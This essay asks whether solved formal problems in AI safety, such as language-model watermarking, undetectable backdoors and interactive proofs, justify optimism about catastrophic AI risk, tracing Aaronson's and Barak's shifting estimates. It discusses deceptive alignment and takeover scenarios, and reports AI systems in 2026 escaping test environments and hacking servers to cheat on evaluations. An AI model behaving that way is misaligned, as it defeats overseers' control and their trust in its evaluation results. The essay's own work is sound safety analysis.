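# Do solved formal problems in AI safety justify optimism about AI risk?

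## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their makers never intended. Work on the second problem is called alignment. Most of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, try to make it misbehave, change something and test it again. A smaller group, made up of theoretical computer scientists, works with definitions and proofs. Their field studies which problems a computer can solve, how quickly, and which ones no computer could solve in a reasonable time.

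Over the past few years, researchers have turned several pieces of AI safety into mathematical problems. One is how to hide a statistical mark in the text a language model writes, so that the holder of a secret key can recognise it. Another is whether someone can plant behaviour in a neural network that nobody else can find. Theorists have also designed protocols in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and methods for proving that a network never produces a given output. Some of these problems now have solutions. Do these solutions give us reason to think that an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is less likely?

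Much of the work involves a handful of people. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years on leave at OpenAI and now runs a group in Austin that applies theory to alignment. Paul Christiano, a former undergraduate student of Aaronson's at MIT, helped start OpenAI's safety group and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post announcing his leave, Aaronson calls Christiano largely responsible for bringing ideas from complexity theory into the field. Geoffrey Irving worked on the debate proposal with Christiano and is chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Shafi Goldwasser of UC Berkeley helped found modern cryptography in the 1980s, co-wrote a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, and publicly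 supports the research fund UK AISI set up. Boaz Barak, a cryptographer and complexity theorist, works on alignment at OpenAI.

### The argument under test

The optimistic inference runs like this:

1. Theorists have stated some AI safety problems as mathematics and have solved several of them.
2. Those problems are a fair guide to the rest, so AI safety as a whole is more manageable than pessimists say. (Weak joint: from the part to the whole.)
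3. The companies that build powerful AI systems will use the solutions. (Weak joint: from solved on paper to used in practice.)
4. So an AI catastrophe is less likely than pessimists say.

Aaronson came close to the first half of this in 2022. He contrasted himself with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, who by Aaronson's account saw basically no promising directions in safety research. Aaronson had become "more and more optimistic", partly because Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory. But he gave more weight to the arrival of systems like GPT-3, on which people could finally test their ideas. He was optimistic about the prospect of getting anywhere on alignment, and drew no conclusion there about the odds of catastrophe.

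The inference from solved problems to AI risk as a whole looks weak because of how theorists choose their problems. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), Aaronson explained that he wanted projects that he could deploy in current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and about which theoretical computer science had something to say. He had worried that nothing would meet all three conditions. It's good news that something did, but finding a few solvable problems after looking for them mainly shows that a few exist, not how hard the others are. In October 2025, Aaronson still had no systematic account of what theory could do for alignment, only "a collection of vignettes", as he put it in *Theory and AI Alignment*. The problems outside that collection may include the one critics regard as central, which is getting a very capable system to want, and keep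 doing, what people intend.

A method that works on paper can go unused for reasons unrelated to mathematics. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's watermarking method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike it and switch to a competitor.

### Four senses of "tractable"

A tractable problem is one on which people can make real progress. But the word covers four different achievements: someone has stated the problem precisely, someone has solved it on paper, the solution is efficient enough to run, and people use it. Encryption is a good example because people have achieved all four.

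Secure encryption was harder to define than it sounds. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell report that when they ask students for a definition, the usual first answer is that no attacker can find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. The next attempt is that no attacker can recover the message, but this would allow a scheme to reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. If the definition is instead that no attacker can work out any single character, the scheme might still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell finally require that an attacker who sees the encrypted text can't compute any function of the message from it.

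Goldwasser and Silvio Micali solved the problem on paper in 1982. They rigorously defined message privacy, gave a scheme, and proved that the scheme met the definition if a certain computational problem was hard. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, treats this as the moment cryptography became a science. He also recalls that the early constructions tended to be inefficient, and that theorists and practitioners went to separate conferences and mostly ignored one another. Part of the difficulty is that "efficient" has a technical meaning. Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and that power can be large. An algorithm that takes n<sup>10</sup> steps qualifies, but for an input of size 1,000 it needs 10<sup>30</sup> steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion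 steps a second about 30,000 years.

Practical use came later still. By 2004, Rogaway could point out that ordinary web browsers used a message-authentication method from this tradition, and that practitioners had quietly adopted a principle from the 1982 work, that public-key encryption must involve randomness. But Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with sound security proofs that were broken after engineers put them on smart cards. Attackers measured how much power a card drew while it ran and worked out the key from the fluctuations. The proofs were correct, but the definition of security they used left out power consumption. This is a small case of the specification gap, the difference between the property a theorem proves and the property people care about.

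So the claim that "theorists have made AI safety tractable" is unclear until someone says which achievement they mean, and for which problem. Watermarking has a precise statement, a proof and a working prototype. "The AI won't kill humans" has no precise statement yet, and Aaronson said in his 2022 lecture that such concepts are really hard to make mathematically precise. There is still a case for trying. UK AISI's research agenda, *Computational Complexity Theory*, compares the situation to information theory, where a formal concept of entropy made the subject far more tractable, and suggests that the right definitions might do the same for AI security. But nobody has found those definitions yet, so this suggestion can't count as evidence for premise 2.

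### Worth working on, or low risk?

People often run two conclusions together here. One is that AI safety is worth working on. The other is that the risk is low.

Tractability bears directly on the first. Aaronson told an audience of effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, that a problem has to be both big and possible to make progress on. For years he had objected to alignment research on the second count. He would ask what he was supposed to do about the possibility that a superintelligent AI might one day kill everyone. In his experience, a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory so that researchers can tell when they have taken a wrong turn, and alignment seemed to him to have neither. A solved formal problem partly answers that objection.

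The level of risk depends on much more, including how much of the work people do, whether they finish in time and how fast AI systems improve meanwhile. Aaronson gave a risk estimate nine months after his announcement, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023). He put the chance that the generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he's right, the work is extremely valuable, but the risk stays high if nobody does it.

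Current optimists among alignment researchers also distinguish the two. Jan Leike of Anthropic writes in *Alignment is not solved* that he has never been more hopeful, but warns that a problem being solvable doesn't mean it has been solved. His hope rests on automated audits in which newer models misbehave less, not on a theorem. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, Barak reports that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have grown more capable. But he says the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes, so the danger can grow even as alignment improves.

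### What theoretical computer scientists do

A security proof starts with a definition of what the adversary can do and what counts as a break. Katz and Lindell stress that the definition assumes nothing about the adversary's strategy, since nobody can foresee it. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve another problem, such as factoring enormous numbers, that experts have failed to solve quickly. The belief that this other problem is hard is called a hardness assumption. It is almost always unproven, so most security theorems have the form "if this problem is hard, then this scheme is safe". A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instances, and hard on average if fast algorithms fail on typical random ones. Aaronson gives the example of Minesweeper, where optimal play is known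 to be hard in the worst case, but in 2022 he knew of no results about typical boards. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because users pick their keys at random and a cipher that resists attack only for a few rare keys is useless.

Safety problems appeal to people with these habits because a system much smarter than the ones researchers have tested looks a lot like the cryptographer's adversary. *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* (Aaronson, 2024) describes alignment research so far as "almost entirely empirical", and the fear is that methods supported only by experiments will fail against such a system. UK AISI illustrates this by contrasting random and strategic failure. A guarantee from learning theory might limit a model to, say, one bad answer in a thousand, which allows a thousand failures over a million answers. If they occur at random, most may land on something trivial,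 but a capable model might be able to choose where they occur. A core aim of the institute's fund and conference was therefore to bring in more complexity theorists and other specialists, including people who had never worked on safety (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*).

### Pseudorandom functions, undetectability and interactive proofs

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali formalised them in 1984, as Bogdanov and Rosen recount in *Pseudorandom Functions*. A table listing an independent coin flip for every possible 128-bit input would have 2<sup>128</sup> rows, far too many to store. A pseudorandom function replaces the table with a short secret key and a quick calculation that lets anyone with the key compute any entry.

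"Might as well be" has an exact meaning, which Rogaway explains through a game. A program called a distinguisher, D, asks for outputs and receives them either from the keyed function or from a source of true randomness. It then guesses which, answering 1 for the keyed function and 0 for true randomness. Its advantage is

Adv(D) = Pr[D answers 1 when the source is the keyed function] − Pr[D answers 1 when the source is truly random].

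An advantage of 0.9 means D can tell the two apart very well, and an advantage of 2<sup>−40</sup> means it can barely do so. Rogaway gives an example of a bad design for a simpler case, a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. The bad generator turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros. A distinguisher that answers 1 whenever it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2<sup>−200</sup>, which is almost 1. A design is secure if every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage.

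The distinguisher has to be efficient because, with unlimited time, it could try every key and see whether one of them reproduced the outputs. For a 128-bit key, that would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts. Something is computationally undetectable when no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from the normal case, under a stated hardness assumption. The same game works for other pairs, such as watermarked and unwatermarked text, or a neural network with a backdoor and a clean one. In each case, there may be a difference that an unlimited search might find.

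An interactive proof is a protocol in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. For example, suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be convinced that the colours differ without seeing the difference herself or assuming anything about the prover's motives.

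The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that such protocols exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation took longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The verifier needs only modest computing time and random coin tosses. She also needs the claim in mathematical form before she can ask her first question.

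## What theorists have said about the risk, and on what grounds

Aaronson had been working on watermarks and backdoors at OpenAI for about nine months when he put the risk at about 2%. He first gave that number in answer to a different question. He defended it mostly with arguments about philosophy and history, and never offered his OpenAI work as a reason for it. He became far more worried in 2026 in response to what AI systems had started to do.

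### Where the 2% came from

In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-based chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot soon produced messages declaring love for a *New York Times* reporter. People wrote to Aaronson to complain that OpenAI was gambling with humanity's future. He replied in *Should GPT exist?* that he wanted language models to be part of the world, and that curiosity was a central reason. A later model might prove the great open conjectures in mathematics or find the quantum theory of gravity, and he wanted to see the answers.

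To put a figure on how much he wanted this, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something equally final) that the person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

A Faust parameter is a preference, and it's compatible with any belief about the actual risk. Someone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 could think the risk is one in a million and favour going ahead, or think it's 90% and want to shut everything down. An early commenter on the post couldn't see a reasonable argument for putting the risk below 0.02 and thought 0.3 was nearer the lower limit, which would mean that GPT shouldn't exist by Aaronson's standard.

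Other readers took 0.02 as a forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, asked why Aaronson believed the probability was "merely" 2%. In March, Aaronson pointed out that he had never said so and warned that any justification he gave might end in made-up numbers, but he then gave a forecast of about 2%.

His second answer may well have been anchored to his first, because he gave the same figure in quick succession for two unrelated questions, the second time after people had already attributed it to him. Taken literally, the two answers would put the risk exactly at the limit of what he would tolerate. But he didn't use the Faust parameter to decide what to do. He thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, and on balance he favoured continuing with "extreme caution".

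By December 2023, people with much higher estimates were mocking the 2%. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, explained that he had reached it by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the figure his friends in the AI risk community might consider sane, about 50%, and the figure all his other friends might consider sane, about 0.1%. That way, both camps would sneer at him equally. The arithmetic works:

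√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022.

An ordinary average of the same two figures would have given about 25%. He was joking, but he was fairly candid about how little basis he had for the 2%. He had no model of AI development that produced it, and he didn't use a theorem to reach it.

### What the 2% leaves out

Aaronson's 2% covers only extinction in which the AI race is a central cause, which is much narrower than "AI goes badly". Even before the AI boom, he thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and the collapse of ecosystems, and he didn't think AI had lowered it. He also expected AI to be involved in any catastrophe that did happen, since it would soon be involved in everything.

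If a president launched nuclear missiles on the advice of an AI system that had misread a radar signal, AI would certainly be involved, but whether it was central would be debatable. One could also blame the president, the arms race or whoever bought the software. Aaronson expected the survivors of a real catastrophe to have this argument. He compared it to the argument over whether Facebook's recommendation algorithm put Donald Trump in office in 2016, a claim he considered plausible but impossible to settle.

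In December, Aaronson attached the 2% to something narrower still, the "paperclip maximizer", the standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because people are in the way. He said his probability of an existential catastrophe in which AI is causally involved in some way was "much higher", but gave no figure. If 2% is right for the paperclip scenario alone, his March figure should have been larger, because the AI race could also cause extinction in other ways, for example by helping a terrorist design a virus. I wouldn't read much into this, and neither would he, since he said his main interest was in unsettling people's confidence about what counts as AI doom.

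He invited readers to post their own estimates, provided they defined the event. The computer scientist Ernie Davis gave a less than 1% chance that AI would be the primary driver of an apocalyptic scenario within the next 200 years, because he thought there were much greater dangers. He added that he had once predicted with perfect confidence that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, so his predictions clearly weren't worth much.

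### The arguments behind the number

Aaronson's main argument in March 2023 was about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Pessimists need some version of it, because otherwise a sufficiently intelligent AI might come to see that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mainly about heroin. But he denies that this would happen easily, because someone would normally have to work to separate the intelligence from the goals. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in contrast to the right angle that "orthogonal" implies.

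His evidence comes from human history. He credits education with improving people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He describes the Second World War as an enormous test of the orthogonality thesis, in which the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists.

This history is thin support for a claim about AI, and it's selective. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that German universities were among the best in the world in the decades before the Nazis took power. The larger problem is that education works on people, who have already evolved some capacity for empathy, whereas a neural network might learn every detail of moral philosophy only as facts about what humans say. Aaronson anticipated this objection, admitting that he was reasoning from human metaphors and guessing that Yudkowsky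 could easily list 30 differences between the AI case and the human one.

He also doubted that powerful AI systems would pursue a single goal. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, as predicting the next word accurately, as both, or as neither. Future systems might also have partial or changeable goals, and the paperclip story would then be a poor guide to them.

Yudkowsky answered this point the next month, in a comment on another of Aaronson's posts. He said the danger never depended on the AI having one simple goal. An AI could have thousands of desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy. If the remaining 10% call for using up all the nearby galaxies, and none of the desires includes humans living happily, the result for us is the same. I think he's right that the number of goals matters much less than whether any of them is insatiable.

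Barak replied to Yudkowsky in the same thread. He agreed that a thousand insatiable goals are no better than one, and asked why an AI would have any. He argued that people have learned from bad experience to recoil from goals that would consume all the earth's resources, and have become more concerned with preserving other species. Part of the reason is that nobody can foresee what they will need later. Barak expects the future to stay uncertain even for a very intelligent AI, so it would have the same reason to be careful. He compared this caution to Harvard's management of its endowment, which has to last for centuries. He thought it would be odd for an AI to conclude that intelligent carbon-based life could never be useful.

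This is a reason for an AI to keep some humans around, but a weak reason to keep all eight billion or to leave humans in charge. People conserve gorillas, for example, but mostly in reserves whose boundaries people set.

Barak had raised another doubt in March, in a comment on Aaronson's post. Pessimists worry about deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves perfectly while it waits for the right moment to take over. Barak objected that modern AI systems couldn't do anything perfectly, and still made embarrassing mistakes in labelling pictures more than a decade after the breakthrough in image recognition. The objection was fair for the systems of 2023, but it weakens as systems become more reliable. A deceptive AI also wouldn't need to be perfect, as long as people missed its mistakes or explained them away.

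Barak gave no probability in either comment. He is a cryptographer, but his arguments here rest on how neural networks behave and on an analogy with human prudence, and they require no knowledge of security proofs.

Aaronson does mention his technical work in his March post, when he describes a trip to the Bay Area. His friends in the AI risk community asked how he could defend working for OpenAI. He answered that his job was to make its products safer, through watermarking, cryptographic backdoors and so on, and asked whether they would rather he stopped. They said that they loved what he was doing and that he should carry on, but they wanted to know why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" while doing it. Neither he nor his friends treated the work as evidence about how high the risk is.

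He called his reply to them emotional. The demand to fear something because it is alien and very intelligent reminded him of the bullies who tormented him at school, and he didn't want to join them. This explains his mood, but he didn't present it as grounds for the 2%.

### Gradual progress as a link between tractability and risk

Aaronson came closest to connecting tractability with risk when he discussed how suddenly AI might become dangerous. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, researchers can study weak versions of them and correct their mistakes. That would make the problem easier to work on and plausibly make the world safer.

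In *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), Aaronson jokingly divided people who worry about AI into an Orthodox branch around Yudkowsky and a Reform branch that included himself. By his account, the Orthodox fear an AI that looks harmless and then, within hours or days, is plotting to kill everyone, and they see little value in safety research on current systems. The Reform branch considers such research one of the only ways to get feedback on which ideas work, although critics doubt that its lessons will apply to far more capable models.

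Adherents of the Reform position worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as about AI acting on its own, and they expect misuse to become an existential danger much earlier. Their typical disaster is a "slow-moving trainwreck" that well-informed people see coming decades ahead but can't prevent because they can't line up everyone's incentives. More theorems wouldn't help much with that problem. Adherents don't claim that things will probably be fine, though they expect even a hostile superintelligence to need a stable power supply, ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies, which would make a sudden takeover harder.

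Earlier that November, Aaronson had defended the focus on gradual scenarios in the discussion after his lecture to effective altruists. He complained that Yudkowsky answers every safety proposal by saying that the AI will be smarter than that. Aaronson argued that if this answer is always right, nothing anyone does will help, so researchers might as well assume it's wrong and work on futures in which they have time to learn. In those futures, an AI that tries to kill everyone and is "really inept at it" comes before one that could do it in seconds. He added that he also found these futures more plausible, but that he would give the same advice even if he didn't.

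Aaronson paired the two ideas again in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, where he said that the gradual development of deception was "both more plausible and also more productive to work on". Filan published the interview in April 2023 but recorded it before the Bing chatbot came out, and so before the Faust parameter and the 2%.

Only the first half of that phrase bears on the risk. A researcher might think there is a 60% chance that AI becomes dangerous overnight, in which case everyone dies whatever she does. She should still spend all her time on the other 40%, because her work can only make a difference there. She would make the same choice if she put the chance of a sudden jump at 10%. So we can't tell from her work on gradual scenarios, even if she solves problems in them, which of these she believes. If she believes the chance is 60%, her estimate of the risk is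 at least that high, however many problems she solves.

Aaronson based his claim that gradual progress is more plausible on experience with GPT. Early versions struggled with the most basic maths problems. Later ones could solve high-school word problems but still had trouble with college-level ones, and they made the same mistakes he had seen in a thousand student exams. GPT's ability to deceive seemed to be developing in the same way. Someone had asked it to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently from all others, without a reader of the code noticing. GPT's program contained a condition called "not five", which was true when the number was five. Aaronson judged this to be about the level of a preschooler, and expected to be able to watch the skill improve.

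This is reasonable evidence, but it's experimental and covers only a few generations of models. He also told Filan that if this evidence proved misleading, and AI systems jumped straight from seeming harmless to secretly plotting against us, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we're doomed.

Filan also asked how stopping students from cheating with GPT could connect to questions of cosmic importance. Aaronson compared it to work on P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. He had written a 120-page survey on whether anyone had made progress towards an answer. He concluded that people had solved many problems which, as far as he could tell, lie on any path to the answer, but that this doesn't limit how much of the path could remain. He similarly thought that making language models safer is a step along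 the right path to alignment, but that nobody knows how long that path is.

That counts against premise 2 of the optimistic inference, the step from the solved problems to AI safety as a whole. Theorists have often solved pieces of a problem and remained very far from solving all of it. Aaronson added, more hopefully, that if today's language models don't lead to existentially dangerous AI, there may be less to worry about. I find this less convincing, since dangerous AI could also emerge from a different line of research, and then the work on language models might not help.

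Aaronson hardly needed a risk estimate to decide what to work on. He agreed with Filan's suggestion that he had joined OpenAI because he saw interesting problems on which he could make progress, whether or not they had much to do with AI killing everyone. He also said that if he were good at forecasting, he would be a multi-billionaire investor instead of a professor.

### Five worlds without probabilities

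In April 2023, Aaronson and Barak described the range of possible outcomes in *Five Worlds of AI*. They modelled it on a 1995 essay by the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo about five worlds we might live in, depending on how P versus NP and the central problems of cryptography turn out. For example, secure public-key encryption exists in one of Impagliazzo's worlds but not in others.

The AI worlds are these:

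- AI-Fizzle, in which progress runs out of steam and AI ends up a disappointment, somewhat like nuclear power.
- Futurama, in which AI is as important as the industrial revolution, remains a tool, and does much more good than harm.
- AI-Dystopia, in which the technology is similar but mainly serves surveillance and a tiny elite.
- Singularia, in which AI systems improve themselves until they resemble a new species, and treat us kindly.
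- Paperclipalypse, in which such systems wipe us out, through hostility or indifference.

Aaronson and Barak chose not to assign probabilities to the five worlds. They also pointed out that Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, so we have always lived in one of them, and proofs could in principle reveal which. The course of AI, they noted, also depends on discoveries, laws and social choices, and humanity could move from one world to another. No proof about watermarks or backdoors could rule out Paperclipalypse the way a proof about encryption could rule out one of Impagliazzo's worlds.

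At the end of the essay, they consider what regulation could do. In Futurama, it could keep powerful people from using the technology for bad ends. In Paperclipalypse, they think ordinary rules would delay the end by a few years at most, and that perhaps only a worldwide ban backed by military force would work. They therefore suggest that, "regardless of how likely one considers this scenario", one might want to focus on the others "for methodological reasons alone". Aaronson gave the same advice in his lecture, and here they say explicitly that it doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. Their interest in the milder worlds is therefore not a claim that the worst one is unlikely.

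### What changed Aaronson's mind

Aaronson has changed his mind about AI more than once. In 2009, he told Yudkowsky on a podcast that for all he knew, superhuman AI was thousands of years away. When people reminded him of this in 2023, he admitted that he had been wrong not to take a much earlier date seriously. He had thought of himself as radically uncertain, but he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would stay the same. The performance of language models changed his mind some time during the pandemic.

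His theoretical training hadn't helped him predict this, and he wasn't alone. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, commented that around 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning theory reasonably well. That theory suggested such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. This is one field's experience with one question, about capabilities rather than safety, but it is a reason not to give a risk estimate extra weight just because a theorist made it.

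In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson still had only vignettes to offer, and he gave no probability of catastrophe. He asked whether putting "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into mathematical form wasn't "like, 90% of the problem". He didn't mean the figure literally, but the remark hardly suggests that theory's successes had made him confident about the problems still unsolved.

His tone changed sharply in 2026. In early March, he spoke at a university panel about the Pentagon's recent threat to commandeer the AI company Anthropic's model, made in a dispute over limits on its military use. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) and the posts leading up to it record what followed. He began by urging people to stop dismissing predictions about AI for sounding like science fiction. Later that month, he reviewed a documentary whose message, as he summarised it, was that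 even well-intentioned tech leaders are trapped in a race to the bottom. He said he would have a hard time improving on it.

He was much more hopeful about the companies in 2022. He told a student audience that his colleagues at OpenAI were serious about safety, "bordering on obsessive", and read them a clause from the charter in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to success. He also hoped that companies would adopt safeguards like watermarking as an industry standard if researchers could show that they were cheap and worked well. His view of the companies matters for premise 3, which assumes that they will use the solutions theorists find.

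In May, after an OpenAI model had settled a famous open problem in geometry, Aaronson wrote that he was throwing himself on the wisdom and mercy of Chris Olah, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside neural networks. He hoped Olah would understand the new systems well enough "to cause them to be nice". Aaronson was partly joking, but he was placing his hope in a group known for experiments.

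In August, Aaronson reported that several AI systems had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers to steal data. People had ridiculed the AI risk community for predicting this. He thought it was good news that nobody had died and that the systems had done it to cheat on evaluations people had given them, not to pursue strange goals of their own. He doubted that this was literally humanity's last year alive.

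Before the events of August, Filan had asked him what would make him more scared. He said it would be the first time an AI deceived humans for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. By his own description, the August events only partly matched this. The systems broke out and stole data, but they were pursuing a task that humans had set.

By 15 September, he no longer focused on that distinction. He recalled that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics used to say they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. Both had now happened, so he thought that to be honest he had to panic. He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. In his 2022 lecture, he had joked that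 he might just be twenty years behind Yudkowsky and would eventually catch up.

It's easy to overstate how much Aaronson conceded. In 2022, he described Yudkowsky as more than 99% certain that AI will kill us all. Calling AI the greatest challenge of our lifetimes doesn't imply that certainty, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% could say the same. Aaronson wrote that enormous uncertainty remained, and he attached no new number to his change of view. But the 2% dates from 2023, and nobody should cite it as his opinion in late 2026.

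He did not cite solved safety problems in the September post, even as a consolation, though he knew about the progress on them. In his 2025 talk, he had praised younger theorists for taking watermarking well beyond his own work, and reported that Google had deployed something extremely similar to his method. This progress doesn't seem to have offset his fear of what he saw AI systems doing. Yet in the September post, he also urged mathematicians to move into alignment research, and recommended the example of Mike Winer, a physicist who had left academia for the Alignment Research Center. He argued more strongly for working on the problem as he became more frightened, so we can't take his enthusiasm for the research as a sign that he thinks the risk is low.

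| Person | Date | Event | Number | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as Aaronson describes him | November 2022 | AI kills everyone | Over 99% | A smarter AI will foresee any safety measure |
| Aaronson | February 2023 | Existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions | Up to 2% (a tolerance, not a forecast) | Curiosity |
| Aaronson | March 2023 | Generative AI race plays a central causal role in human extinction | About 2% | Intelligence tends to improve goals; AI may not pursue a single goal; other causes matter too |
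| Barak, commenting on Aaronson | March 2023 | AI takeover | None | AI systems aren't single-minded, and do nothing perfectly |
| Aaronson and Barak | April 2023 | Five scenarios, including extinction | None, by choice | Focus on the milder scenarios for methodological reasons |
| Aaronson | December 2023 | Paperclip-maximizer-like scenario | About 2% | Jokingly, the geometric mean of his friends' views |
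| Aaronson | December 2023 | Existential catastrophe in which AI is causally involved | "Much higher" | Many possible catastrophes, and AI involved in nearly everything |
| Davis, commenting on Aaronson | December 2023 | AI is the primary driver of an apocalyptic scenario within 200 years | Under 1% | Much greater dangers exist |
| Aaronson | September 2026 | AI is the greatest challenge of our lifetimes | None | AI systems escaping containment and solving major mathematical problems |

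## Watermarking the output of language models

In the summer of 2022, Aaronson was looking for something that a theoretical computer scientist could contribute to AI safety. Trolls had been convincingly impersonating people on his blog, and he realised that GPT would make this much easier. It would also help people mass-produce propaganda, send personalised spam and cheat on term papers. These misuses all depend on hiding that a machine wrote the text, so a reliable way to recognise such text would make them harder.

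In his interview with Filan, Aaronson discussed two simpler alternatives to watermarking. OpenAI could store everything its models write and compare suspicious texts with the record. But people edit what they copy, so the search would have to match fragments, and a clever user could exploit the search to learn what other customers had been using GPT for. The other option is to train a second AI system to tell human and machine writing apart. In early 2023, such classifiers did better than chance, but users found that they labeled parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence as machine-written. Aaronson also expected any given classifier to get worse as language models improved, because language models are trained to predict what a person would write.

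With a watermark, the company doesn't have to find a difference between human and machine text. It creates one while the model is writing.

### Choosing tokens with a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT had about 100,000 of them. At each step, the neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate piece of software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson left the network alone and changed only how the software picks. His method, which Aaronson calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme, works like this:

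1. For each candidate token, the software feeds the secret key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself into a pseudorandom function. The result is a number r between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It then calculates r<sup>1/p</sup>, where p is the probability that the network gave to that candidate.
3. It outputs the candidate with the highest result.

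Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" a probability of 0.3, and the pseudorandom function gives 0.6 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". Then "cat" scores 0.6<sup>1/0.7</sup> ≈ 0.48 and "dog" scores 0.7<sup>1/0.3</sup> ≈ 0.30, so the software outputs "cat". The exponent penalises unlikely tokens, so "dog" would have needed a value above about 0.80 from the function to be chosen.

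Over a random choice of key, "cat" still wins exactly 70% of the time. The candidate with the highest r<sup>1/p</sup> is the one with the lowest −ln(r)/p. If r is uniformly random, −ln(r)/p behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random, p times an hour on average. Picking a token is therefore like taking the first bus to arrive when the cat bus comes 0.7 times an hour and the dog bus 0.3 times an hour. The cat bus comes first 70% of the time. The same argument works for any number of candidates.

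Aaronson says that people found this part counterintuitive because they expected a watermark to make the writing worse. The scheme keeps the probabilities the network assigns and replaces only the random numbers used to pick from them.

### How the detector finds the signal

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. For each token, it recomputes r and adds ln(1/(1 − r)) to a running total. An r of 0.5 adds about 0.7, and an r of 0.99 adds about 4.6. Since the software favoured candidates with a high r, watermarked text should score higher than ordinary text.

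A person writing without the key chooses words independently of r, so each token adds 1 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) shows that the total score exactly follows a Gamma distribution whose mean and variance both equal the number of tokens. Anyone with the detector can therefore calculate how often ordinary text would reach a given score by chance.

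Suppose the model has two equally likely candidates for every token. The software picks the one with the larger r, and the average score rises to 1.5. The general formula, from a proof in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024), is ψ(1 + 1/p) − ψ(1), where ψ is the digamma function. With k equally likely candidates, the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. If there is only one candidate, the average is 1, as in ordinary text, so there is no signal.

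If a text has 200 tokens and each is a fair choice between two options, it scores about 300 with the watermark and about 200 without it. The standard deviation for ordinary text is √200, or about 14, so the gap is about seven standard deviations. About one ordinary text in three billion would reach 300. A cutoff of 250 would catch almost every watermarked text of this kind, but it would also flag about 1 ordinary text in 2,000. A university that checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves would wrongly accuse about five of them, so it would want a higher cutoff or longer essays.

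| Choice at each token | Average score per token | Tokens needed for a gap of seven standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Only one candidate | 1 | No number is enough |
| Two candidates, at 99% and 1% | About 1.05 | About 21,000 |
| Two equally likely | 1.5 | About 200 |
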